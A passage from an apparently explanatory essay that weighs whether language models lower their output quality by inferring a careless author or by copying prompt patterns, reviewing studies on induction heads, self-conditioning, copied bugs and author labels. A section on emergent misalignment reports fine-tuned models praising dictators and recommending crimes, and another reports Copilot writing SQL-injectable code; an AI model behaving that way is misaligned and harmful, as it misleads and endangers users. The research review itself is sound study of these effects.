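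Ye and colleagues then traced the process in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model. On their account, early layers prepare the ordinary answer, which is 2 after "1+1=". The text has a 3 instead, and previous-token heads encode the mismatch at that position. When the model reaches "3+3=", a second group of heads attends to the earlier answers, retrieves the mismatch and shifts the new answer up by one. The researchers call this *function induction*. It resembles an ordinary induction circuit but carries a function instead of a token. Each head contributes part of the rule. For example, one suppresses the ordinary answer and another promotes the number one above it.

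To check this, they replaced the output of six function induction heads with what the same heads produce when the examples in the prompt are correct sums. With 16 examples in the prompt, the intact model had followed the off-by-one rule 86% of the time. After the replacement, it never followed that rule and answered every sum correctly by ordinary arithmetic. Replacing the output of six random heads made little difference.

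Of the research on copying, this result comes closest to reproducing inside a network the way output quality matches the prompt. A page of wrong sums led the model to get the next sum wrong, even though the right answer was available to it throughout. Someone who is bad at arithmetic would make varied mistakes, but the 16 answers on the page were all too high by exactly one, which looks more like a puzzle. The model seems to have responded to that rule, though it may also have inferred something about the writer.

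The same heads helped with other tasks that involve a shift, such as moving each letter along the alphabet or choosing the option after the correct one in a multiple-choice test. But they were much less effective when the rule had a condition. Two-digit addition in base 8 gives the same digits as ordinary addition unless a column reaches eight. Gemma-2 failed to adjust correctly in more than 80% of the sums that needed it. Ye and colleagues say they have found one case of function induction and don't claim that it works for any function. Their tasks are also synthetic. Ordinary carelessness, where the mistake depends on the problem, would be a much harder rule to induce than "add one".

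### Continuing a style

Style can carry over even when the model copies no particular word, meaning or rule. A passage that contains "gonna" and "kinda" makes "wanna" more likely, because these words tend to occur together in the training text. Similarly, the next function in a file should be more likely to have single-letter variable names and no comments if the rest of the file is written that way. The network only needs to have learned which features of text occur together. These associations can introduce something that has not yet appeared in the text, whereas an induction head needs an earlier occurrence to copy.

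People also repeat patterns when they talk. *Construction Repetition Reduces Information Rate in Dialogue* (2022) found that speakers' utterances become more predictable when they reuse a construction, and that this effect grows with repetition. A model trained on human language is likely to learn such habits.

Yan and colleagues found some direct evidence that models continue the format of a prompt. They gave LLaMA-65B multiple-choice examples and measured how much probability it put on answering with one of the four letters A to D. Masking the questions and the text of the options made no difference, but replacing the option labels and the word "Answer:" with equivalents made the model much less likely to answer with one of the letters. So the model kept to the format because of a few recurring tokens, not the subject matter of the examples.

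The evidence on naming and comments is thin. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2024) compared the coding style of five models with that of human programmers. GPT-4 wrote more meaningful comments than the humans did, while the samples from three smaller models contained no inline comments. Each model evidently has its own default style, which a prompt would have to override. But the study doesn't measure how much any model adjusts its comments to match those already in a file.

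Continuing a prompt's style can lower quality in two ways. Code with cryptic names and no comments is worse code even if it runs. The style might also make bugs more likely. If sloppy-looking code on GitHub has more bugs than tidy code, a network could learn to associate single-letter names directly with faulty loops. That association would explain why a model's code fails a test after a prompt whose code was ugly but correct, which none of the copying heads would explain.

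### The argument from parsimony

Surface continuation is appealing partly because it assumes little. Researchers can find induction heads, observe them and switch them off, and there is good evidence for concept induction and for at least one case of function induction. A network with these mechanisms should reproduce some of the flaws in its prompt, even if it doesn't estimate the writer's skill. Author inference requires the further assumption that the network makes such an estimate. On the usual principle that we shouldn't assume more than the evidence requires, supporters of author inference have to show that the simpler mechanisms don't fully explain the effect.

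This is a good reason to check for copying first, but a weaker reason to think that copying is the whole explanation. A network can learn both shortcuts and estimates of the author if both improve its predictions. Andreas's small network learned to identify types of author from unlabelled articles, so next-token prediction can produce variables of this kind. The simpler mechanisms also have to explain the known cases. In the TruthfulQA experiment, a prompt full of conspiracy theories made GPT-3 answer unrelated questions badly, which we wouldn't expect from heads that copy tokens or word meanings.

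A supporter of surface continuation can reply that the model carried over something more abstract, such as a rule or a style. But each step towards abstraction brings the explanation closer to its rival. The third function in the Python file shows how:

| What carries over from the first two functions | What the model might write in the third |
|---|---|
| The tokens "- 1" | The same faulty loop header |
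| The idea of skipping the last item | A differently worded loop that also stops early |
| A rule: one less than the correct value | A correct loop that returns the sum minus one |
| A style: short names, no comments | Cryptic code, which may or may not work |
| Doing the task slightly wrong | Any mistake that fits the task |

In the last row, "doing the task slightly wrong" fairly describes a careless programmer. Function vector heads can represent a task, and there is no obvious reason why a network could not represent the task of solving a problem badly. Ye and colleagues speculate that models may pick up "belief-modifying functions" from their context, and that this might help to explain why they tend to agree with users. If a network derived from its context a function that made every later answer a little worse, that function would have the same effect as a low estimate of the author's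 competence. Author inference requires little more than that, so a supporter of surface continuation who stretches "pattern" to include such a function has conceded most of the argument.

"Pattern" can therefore be interpreted as broadly as "author". Surface continuation is a separate explanation only if it specifies in advance how abstract the copied pattern may be. One version might predict that a faulty loop makes other faulty loops more likely, however they are worded, but doesn't make missing input checks more likely. An experiment could refute that version, but not one without a limit, which could fit whatever the model wrote.

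## Where the two explanations part, and what neither needs to explain

A model can do badly after a weak prompt without estimating the author's competence or copying the prompt's surface patterns. The prompt may leave the task unclear or contain an error that spoils whatever comes next, or the model may reproduce a particular bug memorized from its training data. An experiment that counts these failures as the model matching the prompt's quality overstates that effect, whichever explanation is right.

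### Errors already on the page

*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* reports a very large drop in quality, most of which is of this kind. The researchers took correct solutions to HumanEval problems, flipped one operator in each (a plus to a minus, for example), cut the solutions off somewhere after the change, and had models write the rest. The four main models passed the tests on 41% to 55% of single attempts when given the unaltered openings, and on 0.5% to 3.1% when given the altered ones. They did better than that with no opening at all, passing on 3.9% to 9.3% of attempts.

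In one problem, the program must check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. The correct solution goes through all pairs and contains the line `if idx != idx2:`, so that it never compares a number with itself. The altered version has `if idx == idx2:`. After either line, the code model CodeGen usually wrote the same ending, which returns True if the difference is below the threshold. With the altered line, the function compares each number only with itself, finds a difference of zero and returns True for almost any list. The ending itself is not careless, because it would be correct after the original line.

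In 90% of the failed cases, CodeGen's most common ending was the same as after the correct opening. The researchers also attached the endings it had written after altered openings to the correct ones. This raised the pass rate from 3.1% to 40.8%, compared with 54.9% for endings written after a correct opening. So about 38 points of the roughly 52-point drop came from the error in the opening, and about 14 came from a change in what the model wrote. Some of those 14 points may reflect attempts to work around the error, which would fail once the error was gone.

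The same swap gave a different result on real mistakes from programming contests. The pass rate was 37.8% after correct openings and 4.3% after flawed ones. Attaching the endings written after flawed openings to correct openings raised the lower rate only to 4.6%. The model may have written worse code after real mistakes, or its endings may have depended on other details of the failed attempt. In 25 of the 292 contest pairs, the flawed opening was bound to print a wrong answer for some input, so no ending could have passed.

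The Codex experiment avoids this problem. Its buggy functions were complete and separate from the one the model had to write, so a correct answer was always possible.

### Bugs from memory

*LLMs are Bug Replicators* reports that models do worse on "bug-prone" code, which here means only that the next line once contained a bug. The researchers took 546 defects from open-source Java projects, gave each model the code before the faulty line, and compared the model's next line with the old bug and the later fix. Because the prompt didn't include the faulty line, the study doesn't compare good context with bad, and it isn't evidence that models match the quality of their output to the quality of the prompt.

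GPT-4o reproduced the fix exactly 151 times and the bug exactly 152 times. Exact repeats made up 82.6% of the lines that the study classed as buggy. (The abstract gives an average of 44.44% across models, but the seven figures in the results average about 37%.) The study attributes the repeats to memorization but didn't check whether the code was in the training data. The repeats might also occur because models make the same mistakes as programmers. In the study's example, the programmer and GPT-3.5 both took `iterator2` from `p1` instead of `p2`. If the line above takes `iterator1` from `p1`, as the names suggest, copying that correct line would be enough to produce the bug.

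Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, checked 16,899 pairs of one-statement Java bugs and their fixes against a public collection of code on which their models had trained. For 67% of the pairs, the collection contained neither version. The prompt was again the code before the faulty line. The models reproduced bugs more often than fixes whatever the training data had contained, and did so most when it contained only the bug. StarCoder2-7B also rated the fix as more predictable than the bug in 62% of pairs when only the fix had been in its training data, and in 44% when only the bug had been.

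So memory contributes, but it can't explain why models also favour bugs they had apparently never seen. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that these bugs are natural mistakes, the kind that get past tests and reviewers.

Comparing a clean and a flawed version of the same context controls for memorization, since a memorized bug should appear after both. This control is weaker when the context comes from a public project, because the training data may contain only one of the versions.

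### Unclear tasks

If a docstring says only "handle the list", a model may write a flawless function that sorts the numbers, which then fails a test that expects their sum. The failure comes from choosing the wrong task rather than from writing worse code. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) describes learning from a prompt as "under-specified program induction". The model has to find a process that could have produced the text so far, and usually several could. For example, "Heads, tails, tails" might be the start of a repeating pattern or three random coin flips.

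Flawed examples can create doubt about what the user wants even when each question is clear, as with the sums that were all too high by one. Telling the model to answer correctly should remove that doubt. In both the Codex and the coding-agent experiments, such instructions narrowed the gap but did not close it, so the doubt probably doesn't explain all of it. The Codex result is weaker evidence, because to a base model a comment asking for correct code is just more text to continue. The remedy is a better control condition, as it is for the objection that strange prompts merely confuse the model.

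### Are the two explanations rivals?

If quality still falls after an experiment has ruled out all these losses, author inference and copying might both be correct, because they can describe the same process at different levels.

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, use three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished for studying minds. The computational level describes the problem a system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps that approximate this solution, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry them out. They put Bayesian models at the computational level and induction heads at the implementation level.

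An explanation at the computational level can work without knowledge of the model's parts. For instance, GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29. Ku and colleagues attribute the gap to 30 being more common than 29 in text, which affects a system trained to predict text. On this reading, author inference describes what the model computes, and induction heads are part of how it computes it.

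There is a worked-out case of this in a much simpler setting. In a Markov chain, the next symbol depends only on the current one. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained small transformers on sequences of two or three different symbols. Each sequence came from a new chain with random probabilities, so the network had to estimate them from the sequence itself. If all sets of probabilities are equally likely in advance, Bayes' rule gives:

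p(next is j, if current is i) = (times j has followed i, plus 1) / (times anything has followed i, plus the number of symbols)

In the sequence AAAABA, where A and B are the only possible symbols, A follows A three times and B follows A once. The last symbol is A, so the probability that the next is also A is (3 + 1) / (4 + 2), or two-thirds.

An induction head gets nearly the same answer by copying. It attends to the tokens that followed earlier As, here three As and one B, and predicts each in proportion to its count. That gives A a probability of three-quarters instead of two-thirds, and the difference shrinks as the sequence gets longer. Edelman and colleagues found this attention pattern in their trained two-layer networks, whose predictions came close to the Bayesian ideal, unlike those of a single-layer network.

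A copying circuit can carry out a Bayesian update. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that the experiment assumed unlimited training data and didn't examine how well the networks perform when the prior changes.

However, this update doesn't estimate anything like competence. Each chain's probabilities after A are independent of its probabilities after B, so what follows A is no evidence about what follows B. If the sequence had stopped at AAAAB, nothing would yet have followed a B, so the formula would give each symbol a probability of one-half.

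*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) changed the task so that such evidence is useful. It trained networks on a fixed set of chains, so a network could infer which of them produced a sequence. Suppose there are two equally common chains, one that repeats the previous symbol 90% of the time and one that switches 90% of the time. AAAAB contains three repeats and one switch, which favours the repeating chain by 81 to 1. The probability of a second B is then about 89%, although nothing has followed a B so far.

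Recognising a familiar chain is the closest counterpart here to author inference, and counting is the closest to copying. Park and colleagues call the first method "retrieval" and the second "inference", which is confusing here. They note that both methods are Bayesian but have different priors. The prior for recognition allows only the chains from training, while the prior for counting allows any chain. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) draw the same conclusion in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* from three further tasks, such as estimating the mix of balls in an urn.

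To distinguish author inference from copying, it is therefore more useful to ask whether evidence about one writing habit changes a model's predictions about another. Asking whether the model "does Bayesian inference" won't distinguish them.

Park and colleagues' networks used both methods, in proportions that depended on the number of chains, the amount of training and the length of the context. Networks trained on few chains did well only on those chains. Networks trained on more than 64 also learned to handle new chains, but with 128 chains, further training made them worse at this. If large language models behave similarly, the balance between author inference and copying may differ between models, and even between short and long prompts. But these were two-layer networks trained on ten symbols, so this is only a possibility.

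### An author for every mistake

The formula for author inference adds up the predictions of all possible authors, with no limit on who they might be. For example, one possible author always stops loops one item early but otherwise writes flawless code. After two loops that stop early, this author becomes very probable, and the formula predicts that the third loop will also stop early and that no input checks will be missing. An induction head would produce the same result. Whatever a model writes, a supporter of author inference can describe an author who would have written it, so no experiment could prove the view wrong.

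Bigelow and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 coin flips that repeated a short pattern. With enough repetitions, the model switched rather suddenly from producing random-looking flips to continuing the pattern. They describe this as a contest between hypotheses about the process behind the flips, which the repeating pattern eventually wins. That description is reasonable, but it would also fit a model that had simply started to copy.

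Author inference makes a prediction of its own only if we restrict what counts as an author, so that an author's skills at avoiding different mistakes depend on a shared variable. Suppose each author has a single level of competence, which sets the rate of every kind of mistake. A flaw of one kind is then evidence about all the others, as in the two-programmer example. If authors instead had a separate, uncorrelated skill level for each kind of mistake, the model would in effect keep a separate count for each habit, much as Edelman and colleagues' networks did for each symbol.

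Real skills are only partly correlated, so in a more realistic version, flaws should spread from one skill to another about as much as the two are correlated in the training text. Researchers would have to measure that correlation before testing the model. Otherwise, a supporter could explain away any failure to spread by saying that the two skills are unrelated.

### The kind of page

*Document-type inference* falls between the two explanations. On this view, the model estimates what kind of page the prompt comes from, such as a homework forum or a published library, rather than its author. Xie and colleagues originally proposed something close to this, since their latent variable was the kind of document.

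If a model's output contains kinds of flaw that weren't in the prompt, that would count against surface continuation, but it wouldn't establish author inference. Document-type inference can also explain the new flaws, because a type of document such as a homework forum post can contain both bad loops and missing checks.

The buggy Codex prompts show how the two kinds of estimate could differ. Their tidy functions with subtle bugs look more like a bug-finding exercise, which an expert may well have written, than the work of a careless programmer. A model that recognised the exercise would add a fourth function with another well-hidden bug, while one that inferred a careless author should also make some blatant mistakes.

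Pages with several writers don't separate the two explanations. On a question-and-answer site, a good answer often follows a confused question, so surface pattern continuation predicts that a model that recognises the site should answer well. A sensible version of author inference predicts the same, because the model would make a new estimate of the author when someone else begins to write. More telling cases would be an expert who posts on a homework forum, or a beginner who contributes to a respected software library.

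In the training text, skilled writers probably appear mostly on high-quality pages, so a network could predict well with one variable that combines the writer's skill and the page's quality. For coding agents, it may be more natural to estimate the kind of page than the author, since large projects have many contributors.

### Three differences to test

With these restrictions in place, the explanations make different predictions on three points.

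| Question | Author inference | Document-type inference | Surface continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do flaws of one kind make other kinds more likely? | Yes, if the same writers tend to make both | Yes, if both are common on the same kind of page | Only if they share a pattern or style |
| Does information about the author change the quality when there is no sample of their work? | Yes | Only if it suggests a different kind of page | Only through words that tend to occur near good or bad text |
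| Does one internal variable control quality in general? | Yes, and it follows the writer's skill | Yes, and it follows the kind of page | No, different parts of the network carry different patterns |

The most direct test is whether one kind of flaw in the prompt leads the model to write other kinds, but a model might also do this just by continuing a sloppy style. The good and bad prompts should therefore look equally tidy and differ only in whether the code is correct. Flipping an operator in a finished function is quite a good way to create such a pair.

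A label such as "written by an expert" is a useful test because it gives the model no work to copy. If the label changes how well the model writes, that is stronger evidence for author inference than no change would be against it, since a model that estimates competence might still give the label little weight. With an assistant model, even a change is open to doubt, because the assistant may take the label as a request for expert work.

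If a single variable controls quality, steering it should affect loops, input checks and every other aspect of the code together. Switching off copying heads should mainly reduce repetition of the prompt's flaws. But these heads might also supply the evidence from which the network estimates the author's competence. If quality recovered completely without them, the loss would be shown to depend on them, but author inference could still be true.

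Conversely, a language model might spread flaws just as author inference predicts, but through thousands of separate associations between one kind of flaw and another. Author inference would then describe the model's behaviour well, even though its activations contained no estimate of the writer's skill for researchers to find or steer. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) gives a similar warning about people, against assuming that something like Bayes' rule is at work in their heads just because their behaviour is consistent with Bayesian inference.

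## Does the model repeat the flaws it was shown or make new ones?

Author inference and copying can both explain why a model repeats a mistake from its prompt, but a new mistake is harder to explain by copying. One way to look for new mistakes is to use a task where the right answer changes at every turn, so repeating an earlier answer doesn't help.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) used such a task to study why models fail at long but simple jobs. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between -99 and 99. In the simplest version, the user names one word per turn, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with only the new total. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake by turn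 15 in more than half of its runs, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on.

The decline could be due to the longer context, since models tend to do worse as context grows, whatever it contains. It could also be due to the model's own mistakes in that context, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

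Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history contained no errors, so length does some harm. For the same number of turns, accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. This happened in Qwen3 and Gemma3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, and in the far larger Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3. If anything, the effect grew with model size.

A turn counts as correct if the model adds the new word's value correctly to the previous total, even if that total is wrong. Suppose the first word is worth 88 and the second -31, so the total after two turns should be 57, but the history shows 60. If the next word is worth 25, the model should reply 85, even though the true total is 82. Carrying an old mistake forward doesn't lower accuracy, so a drop in accuracy means the model is making new mistakes.

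The rule would wrongly give no credit to a model that noticed the mistake and replied 82. This is unlikely to matter much here, because even the largest of these models failed to add two words in a single turn without written reasoning. They could hardly have worked out the true total from a hundred.

### New numbers, perhaps an old pattern

Simple copying doesn't explain these errors. With one word per turn, there is a 63% chance that the word in turn 100 has come up before. An induction head could match the two occurrences and promote the total that followed the earlier one, which would almost always be wrong. But it could do the same after an error-free history, so this kind of copying doesn't explain why accuracy falls as the share of errors rises.

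Continuing a more abstract pattern might lead a model to make new errors. Ye and colleagues' models learned to add one to every answer after seeing a page of wrong sums, and a history of wrong totals could similarly teach a model to reply with a number that is not the sum. A weaker effect seems more plausible when only some of the totals are wrong. If half are wrong, the rule "last total plus the new number" has predicted only half of the replies, so a network that tracks how well a rule has worked should rely on it less and give more probability to other numbers.

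Under author inference, this is a low estimate of the writer's arithmetic skill. The two descriptions differ only over whether the writer's other skills should suffer too, and a reply of one number doesn't show any other skills. Sinha and colleagues lean towards author inference. They compare the effect to the way a model's personality can drift over a long conversation, in this case towards "a personality that makes errors", but they didn't test for a personality.

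The paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose the wrong totals, or whether the models' own mistakes resemble them. If every planted total was ten too high and the models' new totals were too, the models had learned a rule. If the planted totals were random and the models replied with near misses, such as a dropped minus sign or the value of the wrong word, they were making kinds of mistakes that weren't in the prompt. The released code and data should at least show how the researchers generated the planted errors.

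The shape of the decline is slightly informative. In the two-programmer example, 99 turns would leave almost no doubt about which programmer was writing, and the more likely programmer would change when about 18% of the turns were wrong. The predicted error rate would stay flat at 5% below that point, jump to 40% around it, and stay flat above it.

Accuracy in the experiment instead fell consistently as the researchers added errors. This doesn't refute author inference, because real writers vary continuously in how careful they are. If every error rate were equally common among writers, a model inferring the author would predict an error rate that follows the share of errors so far. However, a circuit that counted correct and incorrect turns would make the same prediction, using the formula that Edelman and colleagues' small networks approximated.

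The task involves two skills, looking up a number and adding it. An experimenter could plant only lookup errors and check whether the model then adds badly. Sinha and colleagues came close to this when they gave Gemma3 models histories with flawed written working, which shows lookups and additions separately. The models still self-conditioned. But the researchers concluded that controlling the type, number and position of errors in such working would be intractable, and did not pursue the approach further.

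### Why thinking removed the effect

A "thinking" model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Developers train it with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. When Sinha and colleagues turned thinking on in the Qwen3 models, accuracy at turn 100 no longer depended on what share of the earlier totals were wrong, even when all of them were.

They offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may make a model less inclined to continue its context and more inclined to succeed at the task. Or the model may work on each new turn more independently because the conversation history omits its reasoning from earlier turns. In the reasoning they inspected, the models didn't refer to earlier turns, although the models must have used the last total to get the update right.

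The missing reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because models without thinking also had only bare totals in their history. Unlike those models, thinking models write fresh working before each reply. But written working isn't sufficient either, as the results for Gemma3 models with flawed working in their history show. The Gemma3 models differ from Qwen3 in both training and history, so we can't determine which explanation is right by comparing them.

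This result is hard to explain if later training only raises the prior that the writer is competent, as one version of author inference holds. In the two-programmer example, even a prior of 99.9999% in favour of the careful author is outweighed by seven flawed turns in a row, and these histories had 99. Perhaps a thinking model doesn't use earlier replies as evidence about the reasoning it is about to write, or perhaps training has weakened its general tendency to continue the context, as the first explanation suggests.

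The study also found a clear case of surface continuation. When the earlier answers in the history gave only a total, the Gemma3 models stopped reasoning and gave only a total too, despite an explicit instruction to think step by step. Copying this format can lower quality even when every earlier total is correct, because it leaves out the working.

### Mistakes that come back unchanged

In most other studies of models that continue from their own mistakes, the model could be repeating the old mistake or carrying it forward. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, ran the nearest follow-up to the running-sum experiment, using Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off. The model had to process a ledger of 400 records and number each one. It never lost count in its first 8,000 steps. Serval then raised the count by ten in one of the model's own replies in each of 20 runs.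 Sixteen to twenty steps later, the count was still ten too high in every run. When a reminder of the true count came before each message, the model returned to it within two steps.

Under Sinha and colleagues' scoring, those later counts would be correct because the model kept adding one to the previous number. It carried a wrong value forward but did not get worse at counting. This is only weak evidence against self-conditioning, because adding one is much easier than the running sum, and one error after a hundred correct counts provides little information about a writer's competence.

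*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) raises a related objection to the running-sum experiment. A wrong total in the history is a sign of poor work, but the next step also has to start from that number. When an agent acts on something outside the conversation, such as a set of files, researchers can separate these two effects by repairing the files and leaving the record of the mistake in place.

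Copying is easier to see when an agent repeats the same action. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small models that call software tools and often repeat a call that has just failed. The study attributes this to the wording of the failed call. When the error message quoted the call, so that it appeared twice, the model became about twice as likely to repeat it. A second failure of the same call strengthened the tendency by 3.33 nats, a factor of about 28, while a clear instruction at the end of the transcript weakened it by only 0.88 nats. An induction head would have a second copy of the quoted call to attend to, but it is difficult to see why quoting a call should double the evidence that its author is incompetent.

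Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in annotated failures from three agent tests. They estimate that about 20% of the failures in one test, 33% in another and 48% in the third resembled it. But they searched for cases where the annotation described an agent repeating its earlier mistakes, which means many of these failures could also be copying.

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, asked models the same question again after one or more wrong answers. Some tests used difficult science questions with four options, and the researchers presented a randomly chosen wrong option as the model's earlier reply. If the planted replies had no effect on which wrong option the model chose, a third of its mistakes would match the planted one by chance. After two planted replies, 45% to 87% of mistakes matched, depending on the model. After ten, 75% to 99% matched.

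Author inference can also explain this apparent copying, since someone who has given the same answer ten times will probably give it again. A small test with correct programs is more informative. Nam and colleagues showed models a coding problem with a working solution that used an unusual method, then sampled 50 new attempts. Without the example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 13, 3 and 27 different programs for three of the five problems. After seeing the example five times as its own earlier reply, it wrote the same program all 50 times for each of the three. Nothing in the example suggested incompetence, so the tendency to repeat must be strong enough on its own to explain much of what happens when the example is wrong.

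Errors also cluster in ordinary conversations, though the cause is less certain. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which tests models on real patients' questions and follow-ups, found that GPT-5 was wrong 38.6% of the time after a wrong answer and 6.3% of the time after a correct one. In *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), a test on hospital records, average accuracy was 83.3% after a correct answer and 74.9% after a wrong one. Some conversations are harder than others, which would make errors cluster even if each answer had no effect on the next. *EHRNote-ChatQA* also includes questions that depend on earlier ones.

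*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) traces 70% to 90% of errors in long conversations to the model's previous replies. GPT-4o made these attributions by reading the failed conversations, whereas the running-sum experiment changed the replies.

### Spread from one subject to another

The running sum tests a model on one task, so it can't show whether poor work in one area leads to poor work in another. The best-known evidence of such spread concerns bad intent. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues took a language model that had already learned to behave well and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on 6,000 examples of insecure code. When asked about subjects unrelated to code, it sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Unlike a prompt, fine-tuning changes the model itself.

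*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes two explanations similar to the two in dispute here. In the *inference* account, the model uses the bad examples as evidence to revise its estimate of the kind of author it is modelling. It uses that estimate on every subject, so its behaviour changes on all of them. In the *accumulation* account, training adjusts whatever parts of the network help with the bad examples. Some of those parts also affect unrelated behaviour, which therefore changes too.

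A result from Betley's team favours author inference. The broad misalignment largely disappeared when they presented nearly identical vulnerable code as material for a security course, which changed the author's apparent purpose.

To look for an estimate of the author, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter model, read the same responses under two system prompts (general instructions placed before the conversation). One prompt described the speaker as dangerously reckless, and the other as careful and cautious. Because the responses were identical, the difference in activations reflected only what the model had been told about the speaker. These differences overlapped heavily across four unrelated subjects, including code, and had little overlap with similar differences for writing style.

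Nadaf then removed this shared part from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad examples. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size made no difference. Adding the shared part to the original model's activations, with no fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. So this model already had a representation of a reckless speaker that could alter its behaviour across subjects.

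The removal result is less decisive than it looks, because it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, which left nothing to generalise. Nadaf also did not clearly reproduce the effect of the security-course framing. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers than the same step with the educational framing. But after training, the models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time with the insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% with the educational version, the reverse of what author inference predicts. However, dividing a fixed amount of bad data among four subjects increased the misalignment. This fits author inference well, because bad advice on several subjects is presumably better evidence of a bad adviser than the same amount on one.

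Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model takes on an evil persona. They fine-tuned six models on various kinds of bad data and had GPT-5.4 score how evil their answers to 822 user prompts were. They also used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far each prompt was from the fine-tuning data. Prompts closer to the data got more evil answers, with an average correlation of -0.73 between distance and evil score. If the model had taken on a general evil persona, distance should have mattered much less.

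Format also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same, the rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5%. This is a problem for the view that the model infers a malicious author from the content alone. It is less of a problem for the view that the model infers the type of document, since code and advice are different types.

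The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Nadaf found that fine-tuning models separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice changed them in a similar direction. Li and colleagues also found similar directions for medical and financial advice, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated), but not for medical advice and insecure code, where it was -0.04. A model could have a general representation of a reckless speaker, as Nadaf's prompting results indicate, even if fine-tuning on insecure code changes its behaviour mainly through other mechanisms.

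Greater spread to nearby subjects is also less damaging to author inference than Li and colleagues suppose. Their argument works against inferring an author who is harmful in every subject, but a sensible estimate of an author would vary by subject. Someone who gives dangerous medical advice is more likely to give dangerous advice about diet than to mistranslate a sentence. If the training text contains such correlations, author inference predicts the same pattern. To separate the two accounts, we would need to know whether the spread follows the similarity between subjects or the correlations found among real authors.

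### From fine-tuning back to prompts

Fine-tuning results are only indirect evidence about weak prompts. Under author inference, fine-tuning on bad examples would mostly change the model's prior over authors, whereas matching the quality of a prompt depends on the posterior the model infers from that prompt. A model might have a general representation of a reckless writer and still not activate it after reading two faulty loops in a prompt.

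The most relevant test would put narrow bad examples in a prompt and ask about something else. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin and colleagues, 2026) claims that this can produce broad misalignment. In a related comparison, Li and colleagues put eight evil answers in the prompt for four models, then scored the models' answers to 2,000 ordinary user prompts. The average evil score was 17 out of 100, compared with 28 after fine-tuning on insecure code and 50 with a direct instruction to be evil.

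So bad answers in a prompt can affect answers to other questions. But the eight examples were openly malicious answers to broad questions of the kind researchers use to detect emergent misalignment. An assistant could reasonably take them as a request to play a villain. They don't show that a narrow flaw, such as a security hole in one function, has the same effect.

Li and colleagues also found that evil answers after the eight examples did not become rarer as prompts got further from the insecure code used in fine-tuning. They take this as a sign that prompting and fine-tuning work differently. But the insecure code was not in the prompt, so the effect of the eight examples might well have faded with distance from the examples themselves. In two of the four models, prompts further from the code drew evil answers much more often, as we would expect if those prompts were closer to the broad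 questions in the examples.

Bad intent is also a poor proxy for low competence. An author who hides a security hole in working code may be highly skilled, and Nadaf describes the data in such studies as "competently bad". A model that inferred a malicious expert should write more harmful code that still passes its tests, while one that inferred a beginner should make innocent mistakes. The usual scoring for emergent misalignment would miss those mistakes because it measures how harmful an answer is. Nadaf's reckless speaker is closer to a careless programmer than a villain is, but a reckless person can also be skilled.

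Intent may also spread more easily than incompetence. Malicious intent can apply to any subject, whereas skill at one task often predicts little about skill at another. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that nearby flaws had little consistent effect on coding agents' work when they were irrelevant to the new task.

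## Does telling the model who wrote the text change the quality?

A label such as an author's name, job or school grade gives a model information about the writer without giving it a flaw to copy. If models infer who the author is, some labels should matter much more than others. For example, a chess player's rating is good evidence about the moves that follow, but an author's name in a Python file is usually very weak evidence about the code.

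### Two names at the top of a file

Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) studied the security of code from GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant built on a descendant of Codex, in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*. In one experiment, Copilot had to write a Python function that removes an email address from every subscription in a database. A careless programmer might paste the address straight into a database command, which lets an attacker enter commands instead of an address, a weakness called SQL injection.

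The researchers wrote a control prompt and 16 variations, and requested 25 programs for each prompt. They discarded programs with serious syntax errors and checked the rest for SQL injection vulnerabilities, but didn't test whether they worked. Two variations added a line naming the file's author. One named Andrey Petrov, the lead author of urllib3, which was then Python's most popular third-party library. The researchers expected his name to help, because other programmers had probably checked such widely used code for security errors. The other named Hammond Pearce, the paper's lead author.

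| Change to the prompt | Vulnerable programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 6 of 25 | 24% |
| Author given as Andrey Petrov | 4 of 25 | 16% |
| Author given as Hammond Pearce | 11 of 24 | 46% |
| "Delete" instead of "remove" in the comment | 9 of 25 | 36% |
| Comment removed | 13 of 25 | 52% |
| Misspelled names and comments | 13 of 23 | 57% |
| Secure database function added | 0 of 18 | 0% |
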